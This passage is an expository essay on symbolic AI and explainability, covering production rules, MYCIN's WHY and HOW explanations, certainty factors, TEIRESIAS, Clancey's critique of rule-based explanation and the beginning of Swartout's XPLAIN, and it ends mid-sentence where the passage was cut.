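# Good Old-Fashioned AI and Explainability: What Rule-Based Systems Could Explain and Whether Learned Systems Can

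## What was good old-fashioned AI, and what does it mean to explain a decision?

Good old-fashioned AI, or GOFAI, is artificial intelligence that reasons by manipulating explicit symbols according to rules. It was the leading approach to AI from about the 1950s to the 1980s. A medical program of this kind might hold the symbol "fever" and a rule about what fever suggests, and anyone who opened the program could read both. Most AI systems in use today instead learn from examples and store what they learn as numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can simply read in those numbers why the system gave a particular answer. Explainability is the degree to which a person can find out how a system reached its output, and the move from rules to numbers made it much harder to achieve.

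The philosopher John Haugeland coined the name "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI) in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. In a later interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he described the idea behind it, that intelligence needs a lot of factual knowledge about the world and a flexible ability to draw conclusions from it. Computers turned this idea into a research programme because they could manipulate symbols of any kind, with arithmetic only a special case. A programmer could specify the symbol structures, the operations on them and the conditions for each operation, and the machine would carry out the operations whatever the symbols stood for. The approach was called "old-fashioned" because many younger researchers were leaving it for neural networks by the mid-1980s.

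Haugeland used the label for an attempt at general, human-like intelligence. Later writers use it more loosely. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), for example, applies it to expert systems, which are programs that use rules taken from human specialists to handle cases in one domain. The looser sense matters more here because researchers' discussion of how an AI program should explain its reasoning began with expert systems.

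### Symbols and rules

The boldest claim of the period was the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon (1976) presented in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures built from symbols, along with processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if it designates a process the system can carry out.

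Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that people could organize any large enough physical symbol system to be generally intelligent. They presented this as an empirical claim that could be false.

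The hypothesis does not imply that a person will understand the system. Newell and Simon let any symbol designate any expression, so a program would run just as well with "QQ" in place of "fever". But their lecture also shows how people in the field thought about programs. "Neither machines nor programs are black boxes", they wrote, because people designed them and can look inside. If a theorem-proving program gets lost among too many possibilities, researchers can find the flaw by running it a few times and reading the program, without building a hundred copies to demonstrate the failure statistically.

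Expert systems usually stored their knowledge as production rules, which are IF-THEN statements that the program both executes and can print. The main parts of such a system are a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case. *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, by Davis and King, traces the general idea of production rules to a 1943 proposal by Post. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes how the builders of MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics, used the idea. MYCIN was designed from the start to be understandable, to give expert-level advice and to take in new knowledge easily.

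A toy example shows the parts at work. Suppose a lender's knowledge base holds three rules:

- Rule 1: IF the applicant missed two or more payments last year, THEN the applicant has a poor payment record.
- Rule 2: IF the applicant's debts exceed half of yearly income, THEN the applicant is overstretched.
- Rule 3: IF the applicant has a poor payment record AND is overstretched, THEN refuse the loan.

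An applicant has missed three payments and owes 30,000 on an income of 40,000. The inference engine compares these facts with the IF parts of the rules. Rule 1 matches, so the engine adds "poor payment record" to its facts. Rule 2 matches, so it adds "overstretched". Rule 3 matches only after these additions, and the engine then concludes that the lender should refuse.

This is forward chaining, which works from the data towards a conclusion. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which starts from the goal. To find out whether to refuse, the engine finds a rule with "refuse" in its THEN part, Rule 3, and makes each of its conditions a new goal. Rule 1 concerns the payment record, so the program prompts the clerk for the number of missed payments. The conclusion is the same in both directions, and in both the engine can keep a trace, which is a record of the rules it tried, the goal it tried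 each one for, and which of them succeeded.

### Parameters fitted to data

In statistical learning, nobody writes the rules. A person chooses a type of model with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters, and a fitting procedure sets those numbers so that the model's outputs agree with past cases. The same lender could use a linear regression:

L = b + w₁m + w₂d

Here L is the predicted loss per 100 lent, m is the number of missed payments, and d is debt divided by yearly income. The procedure picks the b, w₁ and w₂ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual losses over all the old loans. Suppose these are 2, 4 and 10. For the applicant above, L = 2 + 4 × 3 + 10 × 0.75 = 21.5, and a lender who turns down anything over 15 refuses the loan. The decision is the same, but the weight of 4 for each missed payment came from the fitting procedure rather than from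 a loan officer.

A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear step between layers. During training, it learns its own intermediate features from data and stores them in its weights. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts these learned features with the human-readable representations that symbolic programs use. Some pattern of weights may serve the same function as the concept "overstretched", but it isn't labeled that way.

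Alan Turing (1950) wrote that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the machine's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where programmers aim to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, though he admitted that they achieve it only with a struggle. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, counts the teacher's ignorance among the reasons machine learning caught on slowly in the early decades.

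### What the question "why?" can ask for

Suppose the applicant wants to know why the lender refused. *The What, the Why, and the How* uses the question "Why is that car red?" to show that what counts as an answer depends on who is asking. A physics class wants to hear about light, while a customer at a dealership that usually sells the model in blue wants a different answer. On this account, a reason explains only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way.

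An applicant who asks "why?" could be requesting any of three different things. One is the trace of this decision: Rules 1 and 2 matched, and so Rule 3 did. Another is an overview of the whole model. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, use the standard terms: "local" methods explain a single prediction and "global" methods explain the model. An overview can reveal things that no single trace does. For example, reading all three rules together shows that the program never refuses anyone with a clean payment record, however deep in debt they are, which the lender might well want to know.

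The remaining request is for justification, meaning the reason a rule is correct. Rule 2 doesn't include a reason for using half of yearly income rather than a third. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* contains an example of rules without justification. Babylonian scribes had catalogued large collections of IF-THEN omens by about 650 BC, and according to one, a man who accidentally treads on a lizard and kills it will defeat his adversary. An inference engine could apply that rule correctly and print an accurate trace, but the trace would not show why the rule is correct. Mattioli and colleagues relate this gap to Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why.

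*The What, the Why, and the How* requires only that an explanation approximate the truth, on the grounds that superseded models of the atom still had explanatory power. That standard may be enough for a classroom, but it is too lax for someone checking whether a lender's program discriminates. That person needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches the computation that produced the output. A faithful explanation can still describe a poor computation, as the trace of the lizard rule does.

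### Built in or added afterwards

The toy program's trace is an example of intrinsic explainability, which comes from the form of the system itself. The program prints the same rules it used to produce the refusal. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that accounts for the output afterwards. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists several kinds: a second model trained to write verbal reasons, a map of the image regions that most influenced a classification, a set of similar past cases, and a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one near a single input.

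These methods don't change the original model, so they don't reduce its predictive performance, but their explanations aren't guaranteed to be faithful to how it makes decisions. Lipton warns that a model trained to reproduce human players' explanations of their moves may give plausible but wrong explanations of a game-playing program's decisions. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) calls it ironic that researchers respond to a complex black-box model by adding another layer of complex technique. But Lipton points out that people have much the same limitation, since they may decide by one process and explain the decision by another.

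For models that are supposed to be understandable in themselves, Lipton separates three senses of transparency.

**Simulatability** applies to the whole model. A person should be able to work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. The toy rules and the two-variable regression both pass. Bau mentions START, an emergency triage decision tree (a branching series of questions) that medics can memorize and apply in seconds.

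**Decomposability** requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive meaning of its own, which rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs. Lipton cautions against trusting these parts too much, since the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

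**Algorithmic transparency** applies to the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

The last term has since changed meaning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) both use "algorithmic transparency" to mean a clear path from input to output, without referring to training. Lipton's definition seems more useful, because his other two senses already cover that path.

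All of this assumes access to the model. A system can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and then even the simplest rules don't help the applicant. Turing, for example, wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

### Form, origin and size

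People commonly say that rule-based systems are explainable and learned ones are not. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) calls expert systems "inherently explainable" because they reached conclusions through a set of rules. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026), a survey of a rule-based method called answer set programming, says that people understand symbolic representations, especially rule-based ones, better than those of neural networks. Lipton disagrees, writing that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". He argues that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

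The contrast between GOFAI and machine learning conflates three distinctions: whether a system is symbolic or numerical, whether its content comes from a human author or a learning procedure, and whether it is small or large. The standard examples of GOFAI and machine learning differ in all three respects, but many systems combine features of both.

| System | Form | Origin | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
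| Hand-written rule base | Symbolic | People write it | From a handful of rules to thousands |
| Learned decision tree | Symbolic tests, often with numerical thresholds | Learned from data | Small if someone limits its depth, otherwise often large |
| Linear regression | Numerical | Learned from data | One weight per input, so two or many thousands |
| Deep network | Numerical | Learned from data | Usually millions or billions of weights |

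Symbolic form alone does not show a reader what rules are about. The psychological models that Davis and King describe include production systems whose rules contain only contentless symbols, such as one that inserts CC and DD whenever XX is present. Such a system is symbolic, hand-written and tiny, and anyone can follow its trace, but nobody could say what it is about. The lender's rules are readable partly because they use meaningful names like "overstretched".

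A numerical model can also provide a trace. The regression's prediction of 21.5 breaks down into a base of 2, plus 12 for missed payments and 7.5 for debt, which is a good account of one decision. But with 20,000 inputs, every input can contribute to every prediction, so the trace is as long as the model. Rules and trees handle growth better because each decision uses only part of the model. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions along every branch has 2²⁰ endpoints, just over a million, yet any single decision passes through only 20 questions. Lipton allows for this difference when he suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of a model and the other on the work needed to reach a single prediction.

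This partly settles the disagreement between Lipton and the defenders of rules. A large rule base can still give short traces, but no one can grasp it as a whole, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* makes the same point about models with a very large number of simple rules. Decision trees therefore have to be small if people are to simulate them, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its standard trees for this reason.

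How a system gets its knowledge and what form that knowledge takes are separate questions, though easily confused. Turing's remark was about learning, not numbers. In the same pages he considers a learning machine with a complete system of logical inference built in and a store filled largely with definitions and propositions. Modest versions of such machines exist. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) covers programs that learn logical rules from positive and negative examples and background knowledge.

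A learning procedure run on the old loans might produce a tree equivalent to the lender's three rules, except with a debt threshold of 0.47 of income instead of half. The trace and the overview would be no harder to follow. But a loan officer who wrote "half" may have had a reason, which the lender can ask for, while the only reason for 0.47 is that it fitted the old loans best.

The dispute over explainability depends on which of the three distinctions made GOFAI systems easier to explain. If it was their symbolic form, methods that learn rules or trees from data should restore most of what GOFAI offered. If it was their size, the obstacle is the difficulty of the task, and a hand-written program large enough to recognize faces would be as hard to understand as a network that does it. If it was human authorship, the applicant who asks "why 0.47?" would get no better answer than that it matched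 the data, even if the learned model were small, symbolic and entirely readable.

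## How did a rule-based system explain its conclusions?

MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics, is a good case study because its builders published its rules, its dialogues and some of their email arguments. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects much of this material, so most of the evidence on MYCIN's explanations comes from its makers.

MYCIN grew to about 500 hand-written symbolic rules, too many for a doctor to read through to learn why it suspected a particular bacterium. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the book, Shortliffe added a debugging command called RULE that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realized that doctors could use the same display if it were in English. Over the next two years, Davis replaced RULE with a command called WHY and added another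 called HOW.

### One rule in two languages

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints Rule 009 in both forms. The rule uses an organism's gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into positive and negative, and its morphology, or shape.

| Part of the rule | LISP | English |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) | The gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
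| Condition 2 | (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS) | The morphology of the organism is coccus (round) |
| Conclusion | (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800) | Strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity is Neisseria |

The LISP is executable code. SAME tests whether a property of an object has a given value, and CONCLUDE stores a new conclusion. CNTXT stands for the object in question, such as ORGANISM-1, the label for the first organism grown from a patient's sample. TALLY is the certainty of the conditions, and 800 is the strength of the rule on an internal scale of 1,000.

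The programmers built all the rules from a library of 60 primitives, such as SAME and CONCLUDE, and gave each primitive a template, a phrase with blanks in it. To print a rule in English, the program filled in the blanks, so an expert could add a rule made from existing primitives without writing any explanatory text for it. The English was sometimes clumsy ("a organism"), but the program generated it from the same code it ran.

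The templates also made the rules searchable. To find every rule that could identify Neisseria, a routine took the rules that conclude about IDENTITY and kept those with NEISSERIA in the value slot.

### From goal to subgoal

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, as in the lender example. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives the details. For each goal, such as the identity of ORGANISM-1, the program has a stored list of relevant rules. When the rules can't supply a fact, the program prompts the doctor, and if the doctor doesn't know either, it skips the rule that needed the fact. It also skips any rule with a condition already known to be false, without trying to establish the rule's other conditions.

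The program keeps its trace as a history tree, with a node for each goal. Scott and colleagues show a fragment:

- Identity of ORGANISM-1: question 7, then Rule 009 (failed) and Rule 003 (succeeded), among others
  - Gram stain of ORGANISM-1: question 11, no rules
  - Category of ORGANISM-1: Rule 037 (succeeded), among others
    - Whether the patient caught the infection in hospital: question 15, no rules

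The published tree shows Rule 009 failing on its first condition, the gram stain, which looks like a mistake. The organism in the accompanying dialogue is a gram-negative rod, so the rule should fail on the shape condition instead.

### WHY and HOW

The dialogue starts at question 15, whether the patient's infection is hospital-acquired. The doctor types WHY instead of answering. The program goes one step up the tree, to Rule 037, and prints the rule, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative, a rod, and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The open condition is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that holds, the rule provides evidence of strength .8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The program also prints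 the rule's weak evidence (.1) for a different bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The doctor types WHY again to learn why the category matters. The program goes up another level, to Rule 003, which uses the category to work out the identity. One of the rule's two conditions already holds, because the blood culture came from a sterile source. The other requires the organism to match at least one member of the family on certain properties, including its need for oxygen. The rule assigns evidence of .9 to each member that matches.

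HOW goes down the tree instead. Every condition in the printout has a number, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to find out how the program established that the organism is facultative. The reply cites Rule 027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, produces the reply "You said so" and a pointer to question 11, so a doctor who had typed the wrong stain would know where the error came in.

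A doctor who keeps asking WHY eventually reaches the purpose of the whole consultation. In another dialogue, from van Melle's chapter, the system asks whether the laboratory added a certain enzyme to a culture. After the doctor asks WHY three times, the system answers that it is trying to determine which organisms require therapy.

All these replies are rules or facts from the case. None gives a medical reason why an infection caught outside hospital should point to this family of bacteria. Clancey later made this gap central to his critique of MYCIN's rules.

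### Why not?

Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English, including questions about conclusions the program had not reached. The program processed the language crudely, by matching the words against a dictionary of about 1,400 entries and some 50 sentence patterns, and the user had to name the organism or culture explicitly.

In one published example, the question is why the program ruled out streptococcus for ORGANISM-1. The program finds all the rules that could have concluded streptococcus, then checks the history tree for what stopped each one. The only such rule is Rule 033, which requires a round organism. That condition was already false, so the program never tried the rule. If the doctor then asks why the organism isn't round, the program answers that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

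Sometimes the program doesn't look for a fact because it never became relevant. For example, a doctor asks whether the program found out about a blood count. It didn't, because only Rule 109 uses the blood count, and the program uses that rule to help decide whether an organism is a contaminant, a question that never arose in the consultation.

Rule 112 failed because it would have made the reasoning circular. To identify the organism, the program tried Rule 021, which required information about an earlier organism that might be the same one. That led to Rule 005, which required the current organism's response to oxygen, then to Rule 031, which required its category, and then to Rule 112, which required its identity. The program printed this loop on request.

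The doctor learns from these answers which condition blocked Rule 033, but not whether a round organism would have been enough to diagnose streptococcus, because the program never checked the rule's other conditions.

### Certainty factors

Medical rules are seldom certain, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each conclusion. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* defines this factor as a number from −1, for a hypothesis the evidence has disproved, to +1, for one that is definitely true. Zero means there is no evidence, or the evidence for and against the hypothesis is equal.

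A rule's premise is only as certain as its least certain condition. Suppose the gram stain in Rule 009 is certain and the round shape has a certainty of 0.9. The premise then has a certainty of 0.9, and since the rule has a strength of 0.8, the certainty of Neisseria is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If any condition of this kind has a certainty of 0.2 or less, the rule fails. Shortliffe's team chose that threshold by trial.

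When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties X and Y, the result is

X + Y(1 − X)

For 0.8 and 0.3, this gives 0.8 + 0.3(1 − 0.8) = 0.86, whichever rule is applied first. The stronger rule leaves a doubt of 0.2, and the weaker one removes three tenths of it.

Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. The program originally added up the evidence on each side and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and then a single contrary rule of 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold. In about 1977 the team changed the formula for factors of opposite sign to

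(X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))

which gives about 0.99 in the same case.

The arithmetic appears in the explanations. When asked how it had identified ORGANISM-1 as *E. coli*, the program listed a running total of 0.47 after Rule 021, 0.55 after Rule 084 and 0.74 after Rule 003. A reader can calculate from these totals that Rule 003 contributed (0.74 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.42.

The 0.74 is harder to interpret, and a doctor who read it as a likelihood would have been misled. The program also gave 0.7 to another bacterium, bacteroides, as the identity of the same organism, so these numbers can't be ordinary probabilities of competing answers. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the book's chapter on the subject, reports that most of the factors mixed probability with costs and benefits. For example, rules about burn patients gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal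 and resists common antibiotics.

The team argued about this too. In emails from 1976, Clancey objected to a colleague's use of very small factors, saying nobody had a "sure intuition" about how 0.05 differed from 0.1. Aikins, another member of the group, worried that defining the numbers rigorously would only lead infectious disease experts elsewhere to disagree with them.

The exact values didn't matter much. In 1979 Clancey and Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with every rule's factor rounded to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the recommended therapy stayed the same in all ten cases. With only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, it changed in three. This is probably partly because a single drug often works against many organisms, so the program could change its list of suspected organisms without changing the prescription.

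### What made the explanations possible

WHY and HOW depended on a few design decisions. The small set of primitives allowed every rule to be translated into English. The uniform IF-THEN format let a single routine search and print all the rules. The history tree recorded the goal behind each step. Without those goals, the program could have listed the rules it had used but not explained their purpose.

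The explanations were faithful to the program's reasoning because it used the same rules for both inference and explanation. If an expert edited Rule 037, the diagnosis and the explanation changed together, and no one had to update a separate text.

The explanations were faithful only within limits, though. Scott and colleagues wrote routines called "specialists", each of which answered one type of question and had a programmer's understanding of the inference engine built into it, rather than trying to make the program read the engine's code. If someone had changed the engine without updating the specialists, the program would still have printed the right rules, but it might have given the wrong account of why it tried or skipped them.

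The method also worked only for knowledge written as rules. MYCIN originally chose its drugs with ordinary LISP code, which the explanation routines could not read, and Clancey took on the job of rewriting that algorithm as rules. The formulas for adjusting doses were too mathematical to write as rules, so the team had to adapt that code specially to provide explanations. Both programs were symbolic and written by hand, which suggests that explanation also required the knowledge to be in a form that another part of the program could read.

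### Using the trace to repair the program

A doctor who disagrees with a conclusion can use the trace to find the rule responsible. Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* describes TEIRESIAS, a program that guided an expert through this search and helped write the correction.

In the published session from December 1975, MYCIN has concluded that the patient's infection could be *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, are missing. TEIRESIAS first addresses the wrong answer by displaying the rule behind it, Rule 184, which suggests *Pseudomonas* for a facultative gram-negative rod of unknown category. The expert says that the rule is correct but should not have applied, because the category should have been known to be Enterobacteriaceae.

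TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that might have established this category and marks the condition on which each failed. The expert agrees that both rules are correct and should have failed here, so a rule must be missing. TEIRESIAS asks the expert for a rule that would establish this category for this patient, which is much easier to answer than a general question about what a program should know about blood infections.

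The expert types a rule in English. TEIRESIAS wrongly splits each line of the premise into two conditions, and the expert corrects the result. TEIRESIAS then compares the new rule with a statistical summary of existing rules on the same subject. It displays a message, beginning "I hate to criticize, Dr. Davis", that such rules usually also include a condition about where the organism entered the body. The expert accepts the extra condition, and the rule enters the knowledge base as Rule 383.

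When MYCIN reruns the case, all three errors are gone. With the category known, Rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule, which had failed without a category, now adds *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. TEIRESIAS also stores the author, the date and the expert's reason for the change. Davis required a reason because MYCIN's experts had occasionally looked "in astonishment" at old rules that seemed to make no sense. But the reason stored for Rule 383 is that the program had failed to conclude a category, which explains why the rule was added but doesn't justify it medically.

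This was a demonstration rather than a test. Davis created the fault himself by deleting a rule, and the messages on the screen show that he also played the expert. The session therefore doesn't establish how often a practising doctor could find an unknown fault this way. TEIRESIAS also relied on the assumption that the inference engine worked correctly and any mistakes were in the rules. Still, because the trace was faithful, the expert could change one identifiable piece of knowledge and see exactly how that altered the result.

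### Was the advice any good?

An explainable program is of little use if its advice is poor. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with human doctors in a blinded study. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous disease. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers also included the treatment the patients had actually received in the comparison.

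Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program. They classed each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table combines the first two classes.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
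|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers did not all perform equally well, as expected with a student among them. Ten cases are too few to rank MYCIN against the top specialists, so it is safer to conclude that it performed about as well as they did. Like MYCIN, the treating physicians never missed a treatable cause, but often by prescribing several broad drugs where one or none would have sufficed.

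The raters saw only prescriptions, so the study did not measure the quality of the explanations. It did find that, on one narrow task, a program built to print its own reasoning gave advice as good as that of specialists. A program could therefore be explainable without performing obviously worse, at least where experts could put what they knew into a few hundred rules.

### What doctors said they wanted

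*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey by Teach and Shortliffe first published in 1981, asked 146 physicians what a computer consultant should be able to do. They rated 15 possible requirements from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain decisions scored highest, with an average of 1.42, followed by portability and flexibility at 1.14. The physicians considered explanation more important than never making an incorrect diagnosis, which scored −0.45, or never making an error in treatment, which scored −0.25.

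The sample was skewed toward sympathetic respondents. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, taught by researchers who were building such systems. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who responded to a mailing sent to 149 people. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge that they can't be certain the results apply nationwide, though elsewhere in the chapter they see no reason to expect a national survey to differ much.

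They also conclude that physicians will reject a program that offers advice dogmatically, however accurate it is. The survey is not enough evidence for this, because it recorded only what doctors said about systems that most of them had probably never used. MYCIN provided no evidence of how doctors would behave in practice either. The team had meant to try it on hospital wards but, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, never did, and retired its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978.

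## How good were those explanations?

William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, put its explanations to a harder test by trying to teach with them. He built GUIDON, a program that tutored medical students using MYCIN's rules, on the theory that students could learn what experts knew from the experts' rules printed in English. It didn't work well. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) describes his surprise at "how little the explanation facility could accomplish for a student".

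WHY could only produce rules and goals. Davis had already pointed out that the program lacked the knowledge to answer "why" in any other sense. A student who wanted to know why a rule was right, or why the program asked one question before another, could only get a printout of the rule.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey's best-known example is a one-line rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients less than 8 years old. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls writing an essay about this rule in April 1975, three months after he joined the project. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

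MYCIN advised against giving tetracycline to young children because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens developing teeth, but the program contained none of this reasoning. It could still give the right advice, because the steps from "young child" to "no tetracycline" are the same for every patient.

The experts often couldn't supply the steps either, so the gap in the rules wasn't just due to careless transcription. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, many couldn't, and others answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting conscious reasoning.

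Knowing the reason for a rule matters most when someone ought to break it. A doctor who knows that the only objection to giving a child tetracycline is discoloured teeth can decide to prescribe it anyway when the infection might kill the child. Clancey also mentions an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught it by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but this time freak winds had carried the organisms to them. A doctor who understood how the disease spread could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN could only apply its rules.

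Justifications have no natural stopping point, though. Asking why the drug binds to bone soon leads to chemical bonding theory. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as the fact that black teeth are undesirable. But familiar explanations can be false. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited this explanation, though it remains a good way to remember the rule.

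### A strategy in the order of the clauses

Rule 535 concerns alcoholism. In slightly shortened form, it reads:

IF
1. the infection is meningitis,
2. only circumstantial evidence is available,
3. the meningitis is bacterial,
4. the patient is over 17, and
5. the patient is an alcoholic,

THEN there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3) or *E. coli* (.2).

MYCIN checked the rule's five conditions from the top and abandoned the rule at the first false one, so their order determined what the program investigated and asked, even though order makes no logical difference when conditions are joined by AND. Condition 4 comes before condition 5 so that the program won't ask whether a child is an alcoholic. Condition 1 comes before condition 3 because the expert's strategy was to establish the general category of disease before the specific one.

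A doctor who typed WHY would see these conditions listed with no sign that their order mattered. Worse, "over 17" looks like medical evidence for *Diplococcus*, when it is there to keep the program from asking a silly question.

MYCIN tried all the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, that was because the steroids rule, number 543, came later. A student watching the consultation could easily have thought the order was planned.

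### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds, which the table applies to Rule 543. Under this rule, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids, the cause may be *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* or *Pseudomonas*.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | In the case of Rule 543 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The plan that puts goals and questions in order | Look for factors that widen the range of possible causes |
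| Structural | The categories that organize the rules | Steroid use is one way of being a "compromised host", and these bacteria are unusual causes of meningitis |
| Support | The reason the rule is correct | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

Support knowledge is another term for justification, and Clancey showed that a program could provide some of it. A demonstration program restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a standard story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, the program printed that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and also weakens the patient's defences.

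Clancey considered having MYCIN reason through this story itself, but saw that doctors usually can't confirm the steps. They often work out how an organism got in from the diagnosis, rather than the other way round. The knowledge that justifies a diagnosis is therefore different from the knowledge used to reach it efficiently. Even a perfectly faithful trace would contain only the second kind, so it could not have taught Clancey's students what they wanted to know.

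To supply the missing strategy, Clancey reorganized MYCIN into NEOMYCIN, which kept the plan of diagnosis separate from the medical facts. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 "metarules" for carrying them out. None of them mentions medicine. The program filled in the medical details as it ran and recorded them, so the WHY command could show both the plan and how it applied to the case.

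The patient in the published consultation is Mary, who is 42 and has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. The program asks whether she has a fever. Asked WHY, it replies that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Later it asks whether she has been in hospital recently. This time its reply mentions no particular disease and says that it is asking general questions about her medical history to round out the picture. MYCIN came close to this kind of answer only at the top of its goal tree, in the rule that ran the whole consultation.

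NEOMYCIN had the same gap one level up, because it could not justify its metarules or explain their order. Hasling and colleagues left both problems for future work. Clancey later noticed that making everything explicit also has drawbacks. Doctors often ask a general question before a specific one, and a programmer could replace that habit with the conditions that make it sensible, such as being in a hurry when the specific finding is rare. But the program would then need information about whether the doctor was in a hurry, and it would no longer ask the general question first in other situations where doing so might have helped.

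### XPLAIN and the programmer's reasons

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), William Swartout set out to preserve the missing support knowledge, the reasons behind a program. The programmer has these reasons while writing the program, but it can run without them, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but too much is poisonous, so the program lowered the dose for patients likely to be sensitive to it. It could print its own steps in English. For instance, if blood calcium was above 10, the program set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added "hypercalcemia" to a list of reasons. The second step is bookkeeping, and neither step shows why calcium matters.

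In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One of them asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. The program could not answer, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

His solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the adviser and kept a record of how it had done so. It worked roughly like this:

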